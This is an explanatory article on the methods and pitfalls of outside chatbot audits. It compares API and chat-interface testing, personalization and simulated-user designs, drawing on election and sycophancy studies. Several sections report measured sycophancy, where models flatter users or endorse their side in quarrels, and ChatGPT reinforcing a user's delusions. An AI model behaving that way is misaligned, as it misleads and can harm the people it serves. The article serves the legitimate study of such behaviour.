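# Methodological pitfalls in outside audits of AI chatbots whose answers vary by user, place and time

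## What an outside audit of a chatbot measures

An outside audit of a chatbot is a test of a deployed AI system by people who neither built it nor control it. Academic researchers, journalists and campaign groups run such audits on commercial products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They put a list of questions to the product, sort the answers into categories such as accurate, misleading or refused (a step called coding), and publish an error rate, a bias score or a ranking. For example, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study which found that nearly a third of the answers three chatbots gave about voting were incomplete or outdated. Such a result describes the product only under the conditions of the test.

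Those conditions matter a great deal for chatbots. Suppose two American voters ask the same chatbot "How do I vote by mail?" on the same evening. One is at home in Arizona, signed in to a paid account that she has used for a year. The other is in Georgia and has opened the website without signing in. She gets a list of steps, a deadline and a link to a state office, while he gets a shorter, general answer with no date. Some of the difference may be correct, since each state sets its own rules for mail ballots, but some may be a defect and some may be chance. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a research team at MIT that is studying real answers of this sort. The team said it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

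### From the question to the answer

An auditor can reach a chatbot through its chat interface, the website or app that ordinary people use, or through its API (application programming interface). The API lets software developers send text directly to a model and receive raw text back, without the consumer product around it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divided the path from prompt to answer into nine layers and recorded which they could control, which they could test by varying a setting, and which they could not observe. Most of the differences between the two voters lie somewhere on that path.

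Before the model processes a prompt, the provider also receives the user's account and subscription level, a network address that indicates a rough location, and details of the browser. An auditor can control most of these. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent every request from one network, gave all their accounts with a given provider the same subscription, and started each trial in a browser with no saved data. They could not see which signals the provider used, or whether it had placed an account in an A/B test, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of its product. As a check, they rotated their trials across accounts and found no significant effect of the account. This makes A/B testing a less likely explanation for differences in the answers, but doesn't rule it out.

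The provider then puts a system prompt in front of the voter's sentence, giving the chatbot hidden instructions on, for example, tone or subjects to handle with care. A plain API request has no system prompt unless the developer writes one. Copies of several companies' system prompts circulate in public, but they may be incomplete or out of date, so an auditor who pastes one into an API request can't be sure it matches the one the chatbot uses.

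The Arizona voter's past year of conversations may also affect the answer. ChatGPT stores information about each user, and Gemini can draw on a user's search history. Personalization is the change in answers caused by what the system has stored or inferred about the person asking. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) measured how much answers vary among real users. In its field test, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and handed over the replies. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through the API. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the users' answers, and Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. If each answer were an independent draw at those rates, two users would differ on whether Tesla made the list about 45% of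 the time, compared with 13% for two API calls.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the difference to personalization. That is plausible, but their comparison changed the access route as well as the user, so the system prompt and other parts of the product may account for some of the difference. An auditor who wants to remove personalization can open a new account and turn off the visible memory settings, but can only guess whether the provider still uses other signals, such as a browser fingerprint.

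Even if both voters picked the same model from the menu, they may have reached different ones. Providers can route requests to different versions, and they generally do not reveal which version produced a given answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues matched menu names to API names using company documentation and release notes. One of the API names ended in a date and another in "latest", a label that a provider can attach to a new version at any time. The researchers treated this uncertainty as a central limitation of their study, because what looks like an effect of the interface could be a difference between two models.

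Web search is easier to observe, because the answer often shows links, though these may not include every page the system retrieved. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could disable search in ChatGPT and Claude but not in Gemini, where they put an instruction not to search before each question. Turning search off allows a cleaner comparison between access routes, but it also removes the step that a voter asking about this year's deadline most depends on. The auditor has to decide which matters more.

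Even with every earlier step equal, the answers can differ by chance. A language model assigns a score to each possible next word (strictly, to each fragment of a word), and software then draws one at random, favoring the higher scores. This is sampling. If word *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software draws it with probability

exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

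where *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the draw favors the leading word. Suppose that at *T* = 1 one word has a probability of 70% and its only rival 30%. Two voters then get the same word 58% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the leading word's probability rises to about 84%, and they agree about 74% of the time. One early difference can send the rest of the answer in another direction. Developers can often set the temperature through the API, while in the chat interface the provider chooses it and an auditor can only guess its value. Sampling need not move an average, however. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues varied the temperature on two sets of test questions, they found no significant change in accuracy.

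In the last stage, the provider may filter, shorten or replace the model's answer before it reaches the screen, and the interface adds formatting and citations. An outsider sees only the result, so they cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Changes at this stage can be large. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Google's AI switched to showing only links for election queries in a private browser window between two rounds of the same audit. After such a change, an auditor can no longer grade the accuracy of the answers, regardless of what the model can do.

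An audit of the product therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps, while an audit through the API measures only a few of them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticizes auditing practice for concentrating on models in isolation or on finished products as black boxes, and overlooking the components in between. Outside auditors do this mostly because they lack access to those components. They can establish that the Arizona and Georgia answers differ, and by how much on average, long before they can tell which component is responsible.

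### The target quantity

Since the answer depends on so many conditions, an auditor has to decide which conditions the published number describes. The target quantity, which statisticians call an estimand, is what an audit sets out to estimate, such as the share of wrong answers that a given group of users receives. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a paper on statistical prediction, distinguishes two kinds of estimand. The theoretical estimand is the quantity the researcher would like to know, even if nobody could observe it directly. The empirical estimand is the quantity the data can supply, together with the assumptions that connect it to the theoretical one. In a chatbot audit, the theoretical estimand might be the share of wrong answers that Arizona voters receive about mail ballots in October. The empirical estimand might be the share of wrong answers to 200 questions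 that a research assistant typed into a new account.

A little notation shows where the two can part. Let *c* stand for one full set of conditions: a question, a user, a place, a date and an access route. Let *p(c)* be the probability that the chatbot's answer under those conditions is wrong, and *w(c)* the share of real use that takes place under them. The error rate that users experience is then

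*E* = Σ<sub>c</sub> *w(c)* · *p(c)*

An audit can estimate *p(c)* for the conditions it includes. It also replaces *w(c)* with its own weights, often without mention, through the number of questions and accounts of each type it uses.

The error rate an audit reports depends on its mix of questions as well as on the chatbot. In an invented example, a chatbot errs on 5% of questions about dates and 23% of questions about identification rules. An audit with equal numbers of each would report that the chatbot is wrong 14% of the time. The same chatbot would be wrong on 8.6% of users' questions if four in five were about dates, and on 19.4% if four in five were about identification rules. The same arithmetic applies to the mix of signed-in and anonymous users, of states, of languages, and of weeks before and after a rule change.

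Auditors also need to define what counts as a wrong answer. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a Forum AI study in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Both figures describe the same answers, and a headline could give either as the share that were wrong.

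A usable version of the 14% claim might read: "In the first week of October 2026, 28 of 200 answers to English-language questions about mail voting contained at least one factual error when checked against the state's official website. The auditors asked each question once, through the free web version, from connections in Arizona and Georgia, on new accounts with no stored memory." This wording is clumsy, but it lets readers see that the test did not cover the Arizona voter with her year of history.

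Collecting more answers does not extend an audit's findings to users whose conditions it did not test. If auditors collected 500 independent answers and found 14% of them wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 11% to 17%. With 50,000 answers and the same error rate, it would shrink to about a third of a percentage point on either side of 14%. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on a measurement pipeline for audits of generative AI, points out that extra transcripts reduce uncertainty only about the quantity that the audit's design defines. A claim about other users needs either a sample drawn from them or an argument that links the tested conditions to theirs, such as evidence that stored memory does not change answers about voting rules. Auditors seldom have such an argument ready, and a large sample can make its absence harder to notice.

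### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Critics of an audit often say that nobody could reproduce it, and they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that nobody could repeat the analysis on the saved answers. Repeating it requires only the data and the grading rules. Wang, Ho and Koyejo released their anonymized data, so another researcher can recompute the Tesla figures or try a different measure of spread. If the recomputed figures differ from the published ones, the fault lies in the analysis, but matching figures would not show whether ChatGPT would give the same answers tomorrow. Saved answers are still valuable because the material cannot always be collected again. In *Auditing Algorithms*, an overview of the field, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) write that a central difficulty in studying what algorithms display is that it changes and does not last.

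The complaint may instead concern repeating the test on the same system, where the auditor asks the question again under the same conditions and compares the grades. Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran every question five times and computed test-retest agreement, the probability that two runs of a question get the same grade. In the chat interfaces it averaged 94.8%. Answers were graded right or wrong, so two runs can agree even when their wording differs a good deal. The auditor is also partly assuming that the system is the same, because providers do not disclose which version answered. If a repeat gets a different grade, the cause may be chance, hidden routing or an update, and the auditor cannot tell which from a single rerun.

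The critic may instead expect the same conclusion to hold for a later system. States United's *AI and Elections* audited answers to voters' questions in two rounds, in late 2025 and early 2026. Accuracy improved between rounds, so the first round's error rate no longer described the products by the second. The broader findings still held. The platforms remained incomplete substitutes for official information and were inconsistent in directing voters to state sources. A conclusion that fails on a later model may still have been sound about the model audited, so a provider that answers an audit by pointing to a newer model has not shown that the audit was mistaken.

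### From housing tests to platform audits

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace audit studies to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed them to detect racial discrimination in housing. In an in-person audit, researchers send out testers who present themselves as equally suitable customers or applicants but differ in race or another trait. However, two people never differ in only one respect, and testers who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it. Correspondence tests avoid much of this by using documents instead of testers. Researchers send employers equivalent résumés, randomly assign each a name such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies.

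The same comparison works when software makes the decision. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest record. Teaching slides from Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, list this result among the early milestones of AI auditing.

Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to audit an internet platform:

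- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, ordinary users answer questions about their normal use of the platform or share records of it.
- In a scraping audit, a researcher's script sends repeated queries to the platform, sometimes through an API, without behaving like a user.
- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs impersonate users, usually through invented accounts.
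- In a crowdsourced audit, researchers recruit real people to act as the testers.

They considered the last of these the most promising, largely for legal reasons. They thought that a program posing as a user might break US computer-crime law as it stood in 2014, while a person paid by researchers to do the same thing probably would not. They also doubted that reading code would reveal much, because harmful behavior can come from the combination of an algorithm and its data.

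The housing discrimination studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. A platform audit usually targets one company, which makes it closer to investigative reporting. If one landlord behaves unusually on a given day, the total in a study of several hundred barely changes, but an unannounced update or an unusual routing decision can shift every answer in an audit of a single chatbot.

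Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, later extended the idea beyond deployed products. They proposed separate audits of the company's governance, of the model before release, and of the applications that developers build on it. An outsider with a list of questions can do little more than audit the applications.

### The three designs

Three designs now account for much of the outside testing of chatbots. One is testing through the API, which developed from the scraping audit. A script sends thousands of questions and stores the replies, which makes very large studies possible. Fortune (2025), for example, reported on MIT researchers who had analyzed 16 million chatbot responses about elections. However, API results may not reflect the product people use, since scores through the API and the chat interface do not always match.

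Testing with simulated users is also called a sock puppet audit. Researchers create profiles that differ in one trait, ask the chatbot the same question from each, and compare the answers. Careful researchers add a twin control, a second profile identical to the first and run at the same time, to measure how much the answers differ by chance alone. A field test uses real people with their own accounts instead, so researchers no longer control how the users differ.

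The 2014 list sorts audits by how researchers reach the platform, not by how they judge its output, so it has no category for small audits graded by people. A script can compare two prices or two search rankings, but judging a paragraph about mail ballots takes a person who knows the rules. Election audits such as *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) therefore include separate steps for establishing the correct answers and for coding the responses. That work takes time, which limits how many questions, accounts and repeat runs the auditors can include.

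| Design | What the auditor holds fixed | What the auditor lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Testing through the API | Question wording, conversation history, the requested model name, and any system prompt or sampling settings the API exposes | Questions, models and chosen settings; chance through sampling |
| Testing with simulated users | The product, the question, the time, and every visible feature of the profile except one | The one trait under study; chance, which a twin control measures |
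| Small audits graded by people | A short list of questions, a period of testing and a grading guide | Chatbots and topics; also the graders' judgment, unless several people grade the same answers |

None of the designs holds constant the steps that only the provider controls. An outsider can at best run the conditions at the same time, so that an update is likely to affect them all. Wang, Baumann and colleagues made each browser session and API request wait until all the others were ready, then submitted the question through all of them within seconds. If a volunteer instead types questions into one chatbot on Monday and another on Thursday, a difference between the two may be due to something that changed between those days.

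## Testing the model through its API

Auditors who want answers to thousands of questions usually send them straight to the model through its API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers worked mainly through APIs. They did so partly for convenience, but the API also has scientific advantages that a chat interface lacks.

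### The case for the API

A plain API request contains only what the auditor puts in it, with no account history, earlier conversation or browser data. The auditor chooses the model by name, sometimes down to a dated version, and can often set the system prompt and the temperature. The auditor can therefore change one thing at a time. If a model's answer about mail ballots changes when the auditor puts "I am a Democrat" in front of the question, and the change persists over repeat runs, the added sentence is very likely the cause. In a chat interface, the same change could also come from stored memory, a different version of the model or a web search that returned different pages.

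For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 election questions and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an added phrase such as "I am Hispanic" or "Explain your reasoning". Another 32 control questions from standard tests brought the total to 12,638. Because only the added phrase changed, the researchers could attribute consistent differences in the answers to that phrase. All the models were sensitive to who the user claimed to be. In the first analysis, Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT models.

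The questions also helped separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Some, such as how the election process works, had answers that should not depend on the campaign. Others, such as who would win, had answers that might well change with the news. If a model without web access starts answering the first kind differently, the provider most likely changed something.

This testing was cheap by the standards of survey research. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI portion covered 2.5 million requests at roughly 0.7 cents each. When Wang, Baumann and colleagues later compared the two access routes, they limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid bot detection. At that pace, asking each of the 12,638 election questions once would take ten and a half days.

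Testing through a website also brings practical problems. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the Gemini and ChatGPT websites, but the sites' defenses blocked their software, so they entered 200 prompts by hand. Wang, Baumann and colleagues automated the interfaces, but their software had to type each prompt because one site turned long pasted text into a file attachment. They also warn that the providers' terms of service may forbid such automation.

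The control that an API gives researchers can also make a test less like ordinary use. Cen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for most models, told the models to answer in 100 words or fewer, and cut off the offline models' answers after 128 tokens (words or fragments of words). Three of their 12 "models" were systems with web search that the researchers had built themselves using Google results. None of these conditions applied to a voter who opened ChatGPT in October 2024. The researchers acknowledged that testing chatbots would have represented voters' experience better, but they decided against it because of message limits and because they could not easily stop past chats from affecting new answers without opening new accounts every day.

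These restrictions do little harm when comparing two phrasings of a question, since they apply equally to both. They matter much more for a claim about how often voters received a wrong answer.

### The dispute over the AI Democracy Projects

That problem had already caused a public argument in early 2024. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the nonprofit news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought election officials and AI researchers together at Columbia University. Custom software sent their questions about voting to five models through the APIs, and the participants rated the replies. Burke (2024) reported in *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* that they judged more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. For instance, four of the five models wrongly stated that Nevada voters could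 not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not reproduce a person's normal experience with a chatbot. He added that developers who build on Meta's model should read its guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. The other companies that replied did not dismiss the test. OpenAI promised to keep developing its approach. Anthropic said its model was not trained often enough to give current information about particular elections, and that it would soon introduce a measure to supply accurate voting information.

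The testers answered in Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* that an API was the only way to test models at scale and was also the product the companies were selling. A business or city government that builds its own chatbot on an API passes the model's answers on to the public. According to Proof News, Anthropic and Meta had confirmed that the election safeguards in their chatbots did not extend to their APIs. Google replied that it built safeguards into both its chatbot and its API.

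Meta's objection was sound if the result was taken to mean that voters who used these companies' chatbots got a wrong answer more than half the time, because the test did not measure that. It measured what a developer could expect from the models as the testers had set them up. Developers were already serving the public, so an error rate for them is still meaningful, particularly if the provider has left the safeguards to them.

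Nobody had put the same election questions through both routes, so neither side had evidence of how much the answers differed for voters. On another subject, a Proof News reporter asked whether climate change was a hoax. Claude's API replied that there were reasonable arguments on several sides, while the claude.ai chatbot firmly rejected the idea. The reporter saw similar differences on other simple climate questions. These few pairs of answers show that the routes sometimes disagree, but not how often. Later comparisons found that an API test can understate the product's faults as well as exaggerate them, even though the API lacks safeguards that the product has.

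### The same questions through both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons between March and May 2026. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. For each version, they sent identical prompts to the chat interface and to the closest matching API model, in five synchronized runs.

The prompts came from nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as science, arithmetic and common sense. Running all 28,659 of their questions through a browser would have taken too long, so the researchers used a published selection of 858 that preserves most of the information. Two more cover social bias and specialist knowledge.

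The ninth measures moral sycophancy, using stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. Each story comes in two versions, one told by the person in the right and one by the other person. A model fails the pair if it tells both narrators they did nothing wrong.

All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

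The gap varied widely by benchmark and model. API and interface scores differed by less than half a point on the school science questions and by almost 12 points on moral sycophancy. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the average gap would be about 2.4 points. The cheapest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, passed 72.6% of the sycophancy pairs through the API and 44.2% in the interface. GPT 5.4 Thinking answered 94% of one set of common-sense puzzles correctly through the API and 75% in the interface. In a few cases the interface score was higher. GPT 5.3 Instant, for example, scored about 2.5 points higher there on social bias. An auditor therefore can't estimate a product's score by subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from its API score.

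To give a sense of scale, the researchers compared two successive model versions through the API alone. GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, ignoring direction, while GPT 5.4 Thinking scored an average of 5 points lower in the interface than through the API. They conclude that changing the access route can matter as much as changing the version. This is fair as a statement about the size of the differences, but it doesn't mean that interface users miss out on a generation of progress, because the newer Instant version scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine benchmarks.

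Rankings carried over only in part. The researchers ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and again by interface score, then computed the Spearman rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks. With seven systems, identical rankings give 1, one swap between neighbors gives 0.96, and unrelated rankings average 0. Across the nine benchmarks the mean was 0.52.

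The correlation between API and interface results depended heavily on how far apart the systems' scores were. It was 0.96 on specialist knowledge, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on a general academic test, where every system scored roughly 92% to 96%. When seven systems are that close together, a handful of questions can reorder them, and two batches of API runs might also disagree about the order. The low average correlation is therefore partly due to tiny differences between systems, which make rankings unreliable whether the auditor uses the API or the interface. But some larger leads also disappeared. On the common-sense puzzles, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but trailed it slightly in the interface.

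The interface was also less consistent, with test-retest agreement averaging 94.8%, compared with 96.9% through the API. Most of the difference came from the two versions of ChatGPT, whose agreement was 5.6 and 3.9 percentage points lower in the interface. No Claude or Gemini system dropped by more than 1.6 points.

These results have several limits. The model versions may not have matched. The researchers also used paid accounts, including ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, so the results may not hold for people on free plans. They excluded memory and web search, which could widen or narrow the gap for ordinary users. Most of the prompts were multiple-choice questions, which few people type into a chatbot.

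The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes asking the bias questions one after another in a session with conversation history. A separate check on two systems suggests that the history made little difference. In fresh chats, Haiku scored 83.1% on the bias questions instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

### Why matching the settings does not close the gap

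If the interface differed from the API only in its settings, an auditor could copy those settings and keep the API's speed and low cost. Wang, Baumann and colleagues first tried this with the system prompt. They added publicly circulating copies of the prompts for five of the seven systems to the start of their API requests.

For these systems, test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, leaving a half-point difference from the interface that was small enough to be chance. The accuracy gap barely changed, with the researchers reporting that its average size went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Their table of individual results gives smaller averages, about 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but also shows that accuracy did not move closer to the interface's level.

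The two measures can diverge in this way because agreement depends on how often a system's grade changes from one run to the next, while accuracy depends on which answers are right. A long set of instructions can make a model's answers less stable without making it more likely to make the same mistakes as the interface.

The individual results fit this explanation. On moral sycophancy, the added prompt lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's score from 84.8% to 73.4%, near the interface's 75.6%. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's score from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the interface's 66.8%, and moved Claude Opus 4.6's score away from its interface score. On a sentence-completion benchmark, GPT 5.3 Instant dropped from 88.3% to 63.0%, although it scored 91.3% in the interface. The experiment does not show whether the companies' real prompts would match the interface more closely, but outside auditors have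 only the circulating copies.

Sampling settings did not explain the gap either. The researchers tried three temperatures and two values of top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable words. The averages for any one model and benchmark differed by at most 1.6 points, with no significant effect and no consistent direction. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, because if a model gives the right letter a probability of 95%, a moderate change in temperature will rarely alter its choice. Sampling noise also turns some wrong answers into right ones, whereas the interface mostly lowered scores.

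However, the researchers ran these trials on only two benchmarks, bias and sentence completion, and not on the ones with the largest gaps. They also used only those two to test reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers. ChatGPT may have allowed GPT 5.4 Thinking less reasoning than the API did, which could explain some of its 19-point drop on the common-sense puzzles. It probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off still scored 85.4% on those puzzles through the API, about ten points above the Thinking version in ChatGPT.

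### A gap without a fixed direction

Benchmarks with short answers may miss what happens in a long conversation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT responds to a user drifting into delusional or conspiratorial thinking. The researchers began with 14 opening messages, including one from a person who has slept two hours and believes that the elevators are responding to his thoughts. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the user's later messages. The researchers ran every opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the chat interface, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

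Two assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and their agreement was only moderate. The researchers then added up the ratings and averaged them per turn.

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in the interface, with a harmful score of 12.70 per turn compared with 7.40. It suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the interface as through the API, where it almost never did. GPT-5 looked better through the API, where its harmful score was 1.95, compared with 2.26 in the interface, and its helpful score was 5.05, compared with 3.22.

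With 14 conversations in each group, the gap for GPT-4o is better supported than the reversal for GPT-5. If we treat the conversations as independent, the published standard errors put the gap in harmful scores for GPT-4o between about 1.4 and 9.2 points. For GPT-5, the interval runs from 1.8 points in one direction to 1.2 in the other, so the reversal may be chance. GPT-5's helpful scores are also compatible with no difference. A large gap for one model and no clear gap for the next still rule out a fixed correction to API scores. An auditor who learned from GPT-4o to multiply API scores by 0.58 would have predicted a harmful score of 1.1 for GPT-5 in the interface, half of what the graders found.

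The match between versions was better documented here than in most comparisons, because OpenAI describes the API model used for GPT-5 as pointing to the version then running in ChatGPT. But the conversations could still diverge for reasons unrelated to any lasting difference between the API and ChatGPT. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so a difference in one early sentence could change the next 19 turns. GPT-4o was far more harmful through the API at first, but the two routes had converged by about the fifteenth turn. A test of opening replies alone would therefore have found a larger difference than a test of late ones.

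Lipphardt and colleagues asked whether companies moderate their websites more strictly than their APIs. In October 2025 they sent 100 statements and questions on subjects such as religion, hate speech and violence to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through each company's website and API. Several graders judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or cautious. One AI grader, GPT-4o, rated the website's reply as more moderated in 18% of pairs for both products, and the API's reply as more moderated in 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that websites consistently moderate more.

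The results from their other graders make this less certain. Two human graders, working together, found the Gemini website stricter in 6 pairs and the API stricter in 4. For ChatGPT, the counts were 3 and 1. Differences that small could easily be chance. A second AI grader, Claude Haiku, found the ChatGPT website stricter in 78 pairs and the API stricter in 5, but it matched the human verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which labeled each reply on its own, marked 89% of Gemini's API replies as moderated and 78% of its website replies, the opposite of the general conclusion. The researchers' combined figures for the two products hide that reversal. They also collected only one reply per statement from each route, so they could not distinguish a difference between routes from ordinary variation within one.

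One of the study's measurements, reply length, required no subjective judgment. Gemini's replies were about a third longer through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the website as through the API.

Two more studies also found no common direction. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from four products, using the same kind of Reddit stories as Wang, Baumann and colleagues. They measured moral sycophancy, and also whether a model comforted users the forum had judged at fault, softened its criticism of them or accepted their version of events. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim.

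| What the researchers measured | API | Chat interface | Route that looked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic results, all types, ChatGPT (Klem and Peters) | 63.6% | 81.6% | Interface |
| Sycophantic results, all types, Claude (Klem and Peters) | 45.4% | 63.8% | Interface |
| Sycophantic results, all types, Gemini (Klem and Peters) | 47.1% | 57.4% | Interface |
| Moral sycophancy, DeepSeek (Klem and Peters) | 82.3% | 43.0% | API |
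| Endorsement score, GPT-4.1 (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*) | 34.7 | 12.6 | API |
| Endorsement score, Gemini 3 Pro (*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*) | 15.0 | 35.7 | Interface |

Chance is unlikely to explain the large differences that Klem and Peters found. They sent each prompt through the interface three times and analyzed each round separately, and 15 of their 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion every time. They also repeated the API tests at temperature zero for the three products that allowed it and reached the same conclusions. Auditors also cannot assume that the interface will give more restrained answers than the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both routes, found lower hostility scores through the API.

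Two studies of nominally the same model can even disagree about whether it is more sycophantic in the interface or through the API. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT 5.3 scored 24 points higher on moral sycophancy in the interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues had used the same benchmark on GPT 5.3 Instant in May and found it 3 points less sycophantic in the interface, a difference that could be chance. They tested 100 pairs of stories and Klem and Peters tested 1,000, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain results so far apart. The type of account, the exact instructions or an update between the two tests might explain the gap. An auditor therefore can't safely use another study's comparison to correct their own results, even for the same product and the same kind of question.

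### Claims an API audit can support

An API audit gives direct evidence about the API. If a team reports that a named model with a stated system prompt answered 14% of a list of voting questions incorrectly in a given week, that figure is useful to any developer planning a similar service, whether or not it also holds for the consumer chatbot. The developer's own instructions and search tools may change the result, but developers can rerun the test on their own setup, which chatbot users cannot do.

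Comparisons within the API are also sound. Cen and colleagues could show that a phrase about the user's ethnicity or party changed a model's answers because they controlled the rest of the request. The phrase would probably have some of the same effect in ChatGPT, but the interface's hidden instructions and safeguards could weaken or strengthen it.

An error found through the API shows that the model can produce it, which is a good reason to look for the same error in the product. But a clean API result offers little reassurance about the chatbot, because a model that rarely flatters users through the API may do so often in the interface, as Klem and Peters found with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that leads another by 40 points on factual questions through the API will probably also lead in the product, but a lead of two points may not carry over.

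Claims about how often the public receives wrong answers need evidence from the interface itself. An auditor might hope to get by with a small amount of it, by putting a random subset of the questions through both routes and using the difference to correct the API result. The corrected estimate is

*E*<sub>interface</sub> = *E*<sub>API</sub> + *D*

where *E*<sub>API</sub> is the error rate for all the questions through the API and *D* is the interface error rate minus the API error rate in the subset.

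In an invented example, an auditor finds errors in 12% of 10,000 API answers, then also puts 400 of the questions to the chatbot's interface. In 40 cases only the interface answer is wrong, and in 20 cases only the API answer is. The difference in error rates, *D*, is therefore 20 out of 400, or 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 21%. The interval would have been almost the same if the auditor had used only the 400 interface answers. The 10,000 API answers add precision only when the two routes nearly always fail on the same questions. When they don't, the API is more useful for finding the topics and phrasings that cause errors, so that the auditor can focus the slower and more expensive interface tests on those.

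## Testing the product with simulated users

To test a chatbot with simulated users, researchers open several accounts on the real product, give them backgrounds that match in every respect but one, and ask each the same question. An auditor could use this method to investigate whether a year of stored conversations changed the Arizona voter's answer about mail ballots. The API can't show this because it has no record of her. Comparing her answer with the Georgia voter's wouldn't help much either, because the two differ in state, subscription and chat history.

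Testing the product with simulated users includes the hidden instructions, memory and filters that real users encounter. Auditors who study memory generally have to test this way. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) automated the websites of five chatbots because the companies' APIs do not offer long-term memory.

Simulated users also let researchers draw conclusions about causes. Among real users, party correlates with age, region and writing style, so if a chatbot answers Republicans and Democrats differently, an auditor can't tell which of these made the difference. If simulated users differ only in what they have said about politics, and the chatbot's answers to them differ by more than chance would explain, those political statements are the likely cause.

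### From a new account to a saved answer

To test whether a chatbot explains mail voting differently to someone who distrusts elections, as the election-skeptic user in States United's audit did, auditors first need accounts that the provider will treat as ordinary. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of a 2013 study of Google Search, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues gave each account its own name and profile picture and read the welcome emails. As far as they could tell, Google and Microsoft flagged none of the accounts. More recent audits have taken more precautions. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers routed their accounts through American residential internet connections, matched the language and time-zone settings, and kept the accounts logged in to limit repeat logins.

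These obstacles limit which products an audit can cover. Jarin and colleagues logged in to each account by hand, solving the CAPTCHAs and entering the security codes, before their software took over. They had planned to include Grok, but its bot detection prevented reliable automation. They left out Mistral's chatbot because its free version allowed only about 25 messages a day, and Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped long-term memory during the study.

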